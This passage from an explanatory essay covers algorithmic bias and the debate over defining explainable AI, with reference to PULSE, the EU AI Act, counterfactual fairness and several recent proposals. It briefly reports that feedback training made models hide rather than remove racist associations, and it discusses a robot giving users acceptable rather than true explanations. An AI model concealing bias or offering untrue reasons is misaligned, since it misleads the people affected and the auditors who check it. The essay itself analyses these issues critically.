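In June 2020 PULSE, a Duke University program that sharpens blurry faces, turned a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama into an image of a white man. Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, responded that "ML systems are biased when data is biased", as The Gradient reported. He blamed a training set of mostly white faces, and said the same system would make everyone look African if its training data came from Senegal. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied that she was "sick of this framing", according to Synced (2020). According to *Image Resolution in Black and White*, she argued that focusing on data alone plays down systemic bias among machine learning researchers.

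The data was clearly a cause, but not the only one. PULSE's developers also blamed it, and when they trained the system on more diverse faces, it got people's race right 79–90% of the time. Many sharp faces look the same once blurred, so PULSE has to search for one that fits, and the result depends partly on where the search starts. The artist Mario Klingemann used the same underlying image generator on the same photograph and got more faces that weren't white just by starting the search from different random points.

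In 2021 the computer scientist Sara Hooker replied more generally that choices in a model's design also affect who bears its errors. For example, compressing a model can add errors for under-represented groups while barely changing its overall accuracy. Birhane (2026) lists further choices in *Algorithmic Bias*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. If training counts every error equally, a model may reduce its errors for the majority by making more for a minority, and developers who tune it for overall accuracy may not notice.

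Birhane also warns that a fix can hide a bias instead of removing it. In one study she cites, training language models on human feedback made their outputs less openly racist, but the models still made racist associations when given text in an African American dialect. An auditor who checked only for openly racist outputs would have recorded an improvement.

LeCun's sentence is true if it means that biased data is enough to make a system biased, but false if it means that only biased data can do so. In the example with one income cutoff, every record was correct. A more flexible model would have prevented the errors, and including more people from group B in the data could have shifted some of the errors to group A. The errors came from the combination of the model and the data, and it makes little sense to ask what share each one caused.

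Gebru's objection extends to the researchers' decisions. Even if a mostly white training set fully explained PULSE's output, someone could still ask why researchers chose that set and released the program without noticing the result.

### What providers must check under the AI Act

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. Providers must also consider where the data came from and state their assumptions about what it is supposed to measure. In exceptional cases, they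 may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, if they need it to find and correct bias.

For credit scoring, these duties apply only from 2 December 2027, because of the postponement in 2026.

Article 10 covers the bad sample well, because the file isn't representative. It should also expose the officers' refusals, if the provider has to write down that its labels are supposed to measure creditworthiness and then compares this with what the labels record. The unequal incomes are harder to cover because the data is representative and free of errors. The provider would have to treat an accurate pattern as a bias likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and even then, correcting records would do little about it.

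### What lies behind a dataset

If the labels record officers' refusals, the dataset explains why the model refuses people in group B but not why the officers did. Some philosophers therefore want explanations to go further back. A *genealogical* explanation traces a disparity to the social and technical conditions that made it possible, without looking for a single origin. In the United States, for example, segregation limited some neighbourhoods' access to credit, insurance and education. Their residents became poorer and defaulted more often, and lenders' models then learned to associate living there with default.

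Feature attributions and counterfactuals provide evidence that a model's bias comes from its data, but not proof. For example, if Shapley values attribute a decision to both an applicant's group and her postcode, an auditor might ask why the two are correlated.

Where a bias came from can affect how people judge the model. On one view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, a postcode is a *proxy* for race if past discrimination explains why the people who live there are mostly of one race. Two lenders could then use equally strong correlations while only one of them used a proxy for race, and statistics on the current data could not show which.

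Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, propose *socio-structural* explanations, which explain an output partly by the social structure around the model. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides in advance to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary gets the A, and someone explains that she wrote an original and thoughtful exam. That explanation is incomplete, because several students could have written such exams. Mary gets the A because her exam is the best and the teacher allows only one.

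The hospital's algorithm worked the same way. Only patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, so a patient's place depended on other people's scores as well as her own health. A chart of the features that most affected her score would not show this, or why equally sick patients had cost different amounts.

Even with a structural explanation, an individual case needs its own. The grading rule explains why only one student got an A, but the quality of Mary's exam explains why that student was Mary. Similarly, unequal pay explains why the lender refuses more people from group B, while an applicant's debt may explain why it refused her but not her neighbour.

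### Imagining a person with only their race changed

People often test for discrimination by asking whether someone would have got a different decision if she had been of another race and otherwise the same. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann objects that no such comparison exists, because race can't be changed on its own, as the colour of a car can. In a society with a history of segregation, being Black is partly a matter of how institutions treat a person, where she is likely to live and what opportunities she has. If we change her race but keep all of that the same, the imagined person isn't simply her with a different race, and if we change all of that too, race is no longer the only difference.

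The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar argument by Hu and Kohler-Hausmann about sex. Suppose a model that isn't given anyone's sex predicts who will be a good programmer, and favours people who studied mathematics. If society steers men towards mathematics and women away from it, and this is part of what it means to be a man or a woman in that society, then the model isn't really blind to sex.

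The lender's model has no input for group, so changing the group on an applicant's form would not change its output, whichever of the three histories is true. An auditor who relied on this test would clear the lender even if the model had copied the decisions of prejudiced officers.

Naftali Weinberger replies that one can still study causes by changing the *signals* of race. A researcher could send loan officers pairs of applications that are identical except for names suggesting different races, and see whether the officers' decisions differ. This well-defined experiment would provide good evidence about the officers. It tests only whether they react to the signals, so it leaves open whether race is more than its signals.

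So the objection allows counterfactuals about a model's inputs, but it rules out concluding that race played no part in a decision just because changing one entry on a form made no difference.

### Explanations that are too broad to act on

Every dataset has a history, and an explanation that begins with segregation could be extended back for centuries. A lender might reasonably complain that it can't act on such an explanation. Worse, the lender could use it as an excuse, blaming society for a gap that its own officers created.

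One answer is to hold these explanations to the same standard as others. In Woodward's terms, a condition explains the disparity only if changing it would change the disparity, and someone has to provide evidence that it would. If the lender blames unequal incomes, it should show that people in group B earn less for the same work and that this accounts for their defaults. The lender's explanation fails if applicants from both groups with the same income, debt and tenure repay equally often but get different decisions.

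It also helps to say who could change each condition. The lender controls its labels, its sample and its terms, a regulator can order an audit, and a legislature can strengthen equal pay law. Fahimi and colleagues similarly distinguish socio-technical bias, which gives people grounds for legal claims against a provider and for repairs to the system, from societal bias, which calls for political action. An auditor can stop tracing the history when going further would not change what anyone should do or who is responsible.

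Bias with a broad cause can also have a narrow remedy. No hospital could have ended unequal access to health care, but because Obermeyer and colleagues knew about it, they could see why cost was a bad measure of need, and therefore which label to replace. They could not have learned this from an explanation that covered only the algorithm's inputs and their weights.

A lender may still bear some responsibility when the whole gap comes from accurate data about an unjust world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Deborah Hellman's argument that people have a moral reason not to *compound* an injustice by carrying it into a new area of life, such as from wages into credit. Other reasons can outweigh this one, including the harm of lending to people who can't repay. The lender therefore has to know the history of its data even when it can't correct the data, because only a gap that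 began with discrimination gives it this moral reason to change its terms.

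## Arguments for and against revising the definition

Whether a lender that explains a refusal must also describe the history of its data depends on what "explain" means, and the definitions proposed so far give different answers. The argument for revising them has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People use "explainable" and related words inconsistently.
2. The inconsistency does harm.
3. A better definition is available.
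4. So people should adopt it.

### How inconsistent the usage is

Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, sorts earlier authors into three groups: those who hold that an interpretable model is automatically explainable, those who hold the reverse, and those who use the two words interchangeably. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, note that the terms "interpretable explanations" and "explainable interpretations" also appear in the literature.

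Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), including Rudin, tried to measure how often researchers define their terms. For their position paper, *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, they had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences, mostly from 2023 and 2024. According to the model's answers, 77% of the papers mainly proposed a new method, and 11% formally defined explainability or interpretability. Only 2% were about data attribution (2.7% in the appendix).

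These figures are rough. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. That is about one check per question, too few to show how accurate the answers about definitions were. If the language model was wrong about 12% of the papers on that question, and all its mistakes went the same way, the true share could be anything from zero to 23%. The question also covered only whether a paper claimed to give a mathematical definition, though Moshkovitz and colleagues say that a researcher can state a problem precisely without one.

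A missing definition is also weak evidence of inconsistency, since people can use a word in the same way without defining it. Conflicting definitions are better evidence for the first premise. For example, Rudin would call the lender's three-weight formula interpretable, while Broniatowski would call it an explanation that still needs an interpretation.

### Whether it does harm

According to Fleisher, disagreement over the terms has led to disputes about the goals of the research, how to achieve them, and how to turn them into regulations. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods about the problems they had encountered. Fifteen said they had not known how to check an explanation's quality, and fifteen had found the results hard to understand or to explain to users. Eight had not known which method to choose. In response to another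 question, eight said they had never checked whether their explanations were correct, and five of these assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations.

The survey had only 34 participants, who chose to take part. Even in a random sample of that size, a result of 44% would be compatible with a true share between about 27% and 62%. About 70% of the participants worked in universities, so the survey provides little evidence about companies. Most participants were fairly satisfied, and 26 said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied people may have been more willing to answer. They also warn that practitioners in an earlier study were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

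The survey also does not show that unclear definitions caused the difficulties. Someone can know exactly what a faithful explanation is and have no practical way to test for one. Unclear definitions could plausibly have contributed in some cases, such as importance scores with no stated meaning. If such cases are the main problem, disagreement over the general word "explainable" does less harm than inventors' failure to specify what their methods were supposed to show.

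Some harms that critics mention have little to do with terminology. Afroogh and colleagues cite a study of 457 clinicians whose diagnostic accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they used a biased model that came with explanations. The explanations didn't help them notice the bias, and agreeing on what "explanation" means would not have changed that.

### A checklist for research papers

Moshkovitz and colleagues respond with a five-point checklist for authors and reviewers. The table applies it to an imagined paper about loan refusals.

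| What the checklist asks for | A claim or test that fails | A claim or test that passes |
|---|---|---|
| A precise goal | "Our method makes credit models explainable" | "Our method finds the smallest change, by a stated measure, that reverses a refusal" |
| Claims that an experiment could refute | "The scores show what really matters" | "The model will approve the changed application" |
| A test of faithfulness that suits the goal | The chart looks reasonable | The researchers rerun the model on 1,000 changed applications |
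| A concrete use | "It helps people trust lenders" | "It helps refused applicants qualify next time" |
| An evaluation in the intended setting | A score on a standard benchmark | A trial of whether applicants who get the explanation qualify more often |

They don't expect many papers to meet all five requirements, but they give examples of research that meets each one. Where trials with people cost too much, they would accept an automated test, as long as someone has shown that it predicts how well people do at the task.

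The last two requirements reflect the view that faithfulness is usually necessary but rarely enough. A heat map may correctly mark the lesion on a mammogram and still be useless to a radiologist, who has already found the lesion and needs to decide what to do about it.

The checklist is a sensible response to the harm that the survey suggests, since researchers who use it have to say what each method is for. But it doesn't supply the better definition that the third premise requires. Moshkovitz and colleagues call a formal definition of explanations the "holy grail" and leave it as an open problem. Their checklist also applies to papers, so a lender couldn't use it as it stands to decide whether its own model is explainable.

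### One definition for every system

Software engineers want a definition they can write into a specification. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) compare four earlier definitions in *In Terms of Explainability* and combine them into one. They propose defining an explanation as information that contributes to someone's understanding of the thing to be explained, in a given context and with a given goal. The "someone" is a typical member of a target group, such as the owners of a smart coffee machine or the people who repair it. Leue and colleagues hope to support standards for certifying explainable systems, and cite an analysis that found the AI Act's rules too abstract to yield specific measurements.

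The definition allows one system to explain another, as when a phone app explains what a coffee machine is doing. A lender could therefore meet the definition with a separate program that writes letters about its scoring model's decisions.

"Contributes to" is a weak requirement, however. Telling an applicant that the lender uses three figures from her form contributes a little to her understanding, even if she learns nothing about why it refused her. The first version of the definition also doesn't explicitly require the information to be true. Leue and colleagues notice this and later propose adding correctness to the definition.

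Another unifying proposal, by Zhong, defines the two main terms separately. *Interpretability* is the degree to which an observer can gain a meaningful understanding from something, such as a model or an account of it. *Explainability* is the ability to produce and convey an account "intended" to help someone understand an event or outcome.

The word "intended" matters. Suppose the lender writes a careful letter that its typical applicants can't follow. The letter could still demonstrate explainability in Zhong's sense, but it wouldn't count as an explanation for those applicants under Leue and colleagues' definition. So two attempts to unify the terminology, published about two months apart, conflict.

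Zhong's framework may be more useful than the definitions. It describes any explanation method in terms of five roles: interpreting the data, interpreting the model, interpreting the output, optional further analysis, and combining the results for a recipient. It also records the evidence behind each claim, including its assumptions and limits. If the lender writes in its letter that debt lowered the applicant's score, the record might refer to reruns of the model with different debt amounts. If the lender adds that borrowers with similar debts often defaulted, the record should refer to the past loans. An auditor could then see that the two claims need different evidence.

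But Zhong concedes that an explanation can fit the framework without being faithful or understood. The framework shows where to look for the evidence, though someone still has to decide whether it is good enough.

### Definitions for separate purposes

Another remedy is to stop looking for a single definition and say which kind of explanation each use requires. This is close to Räz's pluralism. Sheh and Monteath worked out a version in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, which they wrote around 2018 and posted online in 2026. They classify explanations in three ways:

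- **Source.** An *introspective* explanation comes from the process that made the decision. A *post-hoc rationalisation* comes from outside it, for example from a program that observes only inputs and outputs.
- **Depth.** An *attribute* explanation describes how the model used the features of a case. A *model* explanation also covers how training data and background knowledge produced the model.
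- **Scope.** A *justification* concerns particular decisions. A *teaching* explanation helps someone understand the model's behaviour more generally.

Together these give eight kinds of explanation. For the lender, "your debt took six points off your score" is an introspective attribute explanation that justifies one decision. Adding that the penalty comes from defaults on the past loans makes it a model explanation.

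Sheh and Monteath say that researchers have largely forgotten model explanations, and the low share of papers on data attribution suggests this hasn't changed much. They criticise a published definition of an explanation as the collection of features that contributed to a decision. Under that definition, neural networks are explainable because there are methods that list such features, but no question about the training data counts as a request for an explanation.

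Sheh and Monteath's scheme handles many disputes well. If one engineer says neural networks are explainable and another denies it, they may have different kinds of explanation in mind. It is less clear who should decide which kind a situation calls for. Sheh and Monteath think that investigators and regulators need introspective explanations, but that a service robot may do better giving its users an explanation they will readily accept than a true one. A lender could use the same reasoning to treat its letters to applicants as a matter of customer experience, and give reasons they will accept instead of the true ones. Separate definitions therefore need a rule about who sets the purpose, and probably a minimum standard of truth that applies whatever the purpose.

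### A new name

Páez thinks theories of scientific explanation don't fit machine learning, and he sees three ways to respond: stipulate a definition, drop the requirement that explanations be true, or accept that "explanation" has no single meaning here. He calls the first option unworkable and arbitrary, and chooses the third. He doubts that anyone will find conditions that all explanations meet and nothing else does, and suggests calling the goal "understandable AI". Researchers could then use any method that helps people understand a model, and whether to call it an explanation would hardly matter.

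An advantage of the proposal is that people can test for understanding, but the new word may be as contested as the old one. Páez accepts that there is no single benchmark for understanding, and that standards change even within physics. In the 17th century, most people found a theory of motion intelligible only if it explained motion by bodies pushing one another on contact. After Newton's success, action at a distance became the standard of intelligibility.

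"Understandable" is also already in use. Leue and colleagues begin with separate definitions of understandability, comprehensibility, interpretability and explainability, all of which concern helping people make sense of a system. Páez also mentions "interpretable machine learning" as an acceptable label, but using it would bring back the dispute about "interpretable". Whatever researchers call their field, the AI Act gives people a right to "explanations", so courts will have to decide what those are.

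### Aims in place of explanations

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that "interpretability" and similar words have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms. Without an adequate account of the concept, nobody can say whether a technical property, such as having few parameters, is a correct formal definition of it. She adds that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justifying decisions or preventing discrimination. There may be other ways to achieve those aims, so people who demand interpretability mistake one possible solution for the problem. She recommends discussing the aims directly where possible.

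Pedeferri's (2021) summary of Krishnan's paper highlights her distinction between causes and justifications. A person who explains her answer by describing how her neurons fired has named causes but given no reason to accept the answer. A full trace of a neural network has the same defect. Krishnan writes that she makes no "decisive case" for everyone to abandon the concepts.

Her argument works well for cases of discrimination. Researchers found the racial bias in the hospital algorithm by comparing its scores with patients' health, without explaining how it computed the scores.

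Evidence that a model is accurate and fair overall is a weaker substitute for an explanation when a refused loan applicant wants to contest the decision. If the lender has the wrong figure for her debt, that evidence won't reveal the error. She needs to learn which figures the lender used. For her, an explanation of the decision is hard to replace, even if it is only a means to an end.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, propose replacing explainability with justifiability. They distinguish *motivating* reasons, which moved someone to act, from *normative* reasons, which justify the act. They think methods such as LIME can at best supply normative reasons, whereas explanations require motivating ones. So they suggest asking for justification openly. One way for a model to be justifiable is for the benefits and harms of using it to be distributed in an ethically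 acceptable way.

Some argue that understanding a system is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting it. People trust paracetamol because of clinical trials and drug regulators, though scientists still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. Conversely, if a simple and otherwise fair program for allocating donor organs lowered a patient's chances by a tenth because she drove a red sports car, anyone who understood the program would trust it less.

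Their comparison with courts is less reassuring. An appeals judge usually asks only whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound, without trying to discover the true motives. In the earlier example of the loan officer's language model, such a review might accept the applicant's high debt as a sound reason and miss the branch manager's note, which determined the decision. Justifying a decision and explaining it are separate requirements, and an applicant may need both.

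The philosopher Scott Robbins argues that explanations help only people who already know which reasons are acceptable, and that these people could program those reasons directly instead of using machine learning. Buijsman replies that we often recognise good reasons without being able to write down rules for them. For example, most people can tell whether someone is driving well, though nobody can fully specify how to drive.

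Alex London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Buijsman replies that they could still explain that they prescribed it because it had helped patients with similar symptoms. A model that makes a diagnosis is comparable to the doctor rather than the drug. The aspirin example therefore doesn't rule out requiring models to be explainable, though this argument doesn't prove that every model must be.

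### A paradigm beyond explainable AI

Afroogh and colleagues think that revising the definition could create more confusion, because they regard the whole attempt to win users' trust with post-hoc explanations of complex models as confused. They describe a paradox in which an explanation that is faithful to such a model is too complicated for users, while one that users can follow is unfaithful or incomplete.

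They instead want experts in each field to test and certify what a system does, as regulators do with medicines. They also want researchers to develop a rigorous theory of how AI models produce knowledge, design systems around the needs of particular groups of users, and study models' internal workings without presenting the results as explanations of the world.

They decline to propose universal definitions, but their conclusion that explanations are unfaithful, or of unknown faithfulness, follows almost directly from their working definitions. They define explainable AI as using a second, approximate model or a measure of variable importance, whose values and variables must differ from those of the original model. If they matched, the original would simply be interpretable. But a lender can tell an applicant what change would have altered the decision, and check this counterfactual by rerunning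 its model. The resulting explanation is true and easy to follow, and although it is incomplete, the applicant may not need more.

Certification would be valuable anyway, and it suits people who want to know whether a model is reliable. But Afroogh and colleagues also say that a system that was always accurate would need no explanation in practice. If such a system correctly refused an applicant a loan, she could still want to know what she would have to change to get one.

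### Arguments for leaving the definition alone

None of the proposals is clearly better for every purpose, and some people doubt that researchers should look for a definition now, because in many sciences useful methods come before precise concepts. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider three versions of this objection. The first is that many existing methods are so flawed that theorising about them may waste time, and it may be better to discard them and try others. The second is that new methods can help practitioners soon, while foundational work takes years. The third is that agreement may emerge from practice, as it did in deep learning, where engineers found designs that worked long before anyone had a theory of them.

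To the first objection, they reply that they want clear goals and tests for future methods, not theorems about today's methods. To the second, they reply that sound foundations save researchers effort they would otherwise spend on dead ends. Their most important reply, to the third, is that deep learning researchers could see their progress because predictions improved on shared benchmarks. Explainability research has no comparable signal, so more methods are likely to bring more confusion.

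The linguist and computer scientist Christopher Potts is more optimistic. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he reports that technical innovation is fast and successes are multiplying, and that he has seen many areas of research go from apparent dead ends to defining the future. The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt research that studies the inside of models mainly for scientific understanding. They criticize methods that claim to help someone, and it seems fair to ask the inventor of such a method whom it helps and how.

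A second objection is that a fixed definition could shut out useful work. For example, the definition that Sheh and Monteath criticise leaves out the training data. Moshkovitz and colleagues don't want researchers to stop developing methods, and they reject a single universal benchmark. But few papers would pass their checklist if conferences applied it strictly, since only 11% of those in their survey included a user study. Asking authors to define what their own method does is much less risky than requiring everyone to accept the same definition of "explanation".

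A good definition may change little unless people have a reason to use it. In the practitioner survey, 18 of the 34 participants had chosen a method because it was easy to use or well documented, and 16 because it was popular. Only 10 mentioned rigorous research behind it. Moshkovitz and colleagues therefore want reviewers to credit researchers for formulating a problem well, even without a new method.

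Lawmakers could require a particular definition, but vague wording has advantages in law. The GDPR's phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" does not specify a method, so the EU's highest court could decide that sending someone an algorithm is not enough. More specific wording can require explanations that no one is able to give. Canada's Bill C-27 of 2022 would have required organisations to give the "reasons or principal factors that led to the prediction". Babic and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this for large language models. A company under such a duty might have to give up a useful model, or be tempted to offer plausible reasons it had never tested.

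Vagueness also causes problems. The GDPR has applied since 2018, but the court interpreted the phrase only in 2025, so companies and their customers had to guess what it required for almost seven years. Technical standards could fill such gaps. Páez notes that a transparency standard from the engineering association IEEE already makes its requirements depend on what the people concerned know. A statute could keep the general word "explanation" while a standard stated what a lender's letter must enable a refused applicant to do. Regulators could then update the standard as models change.
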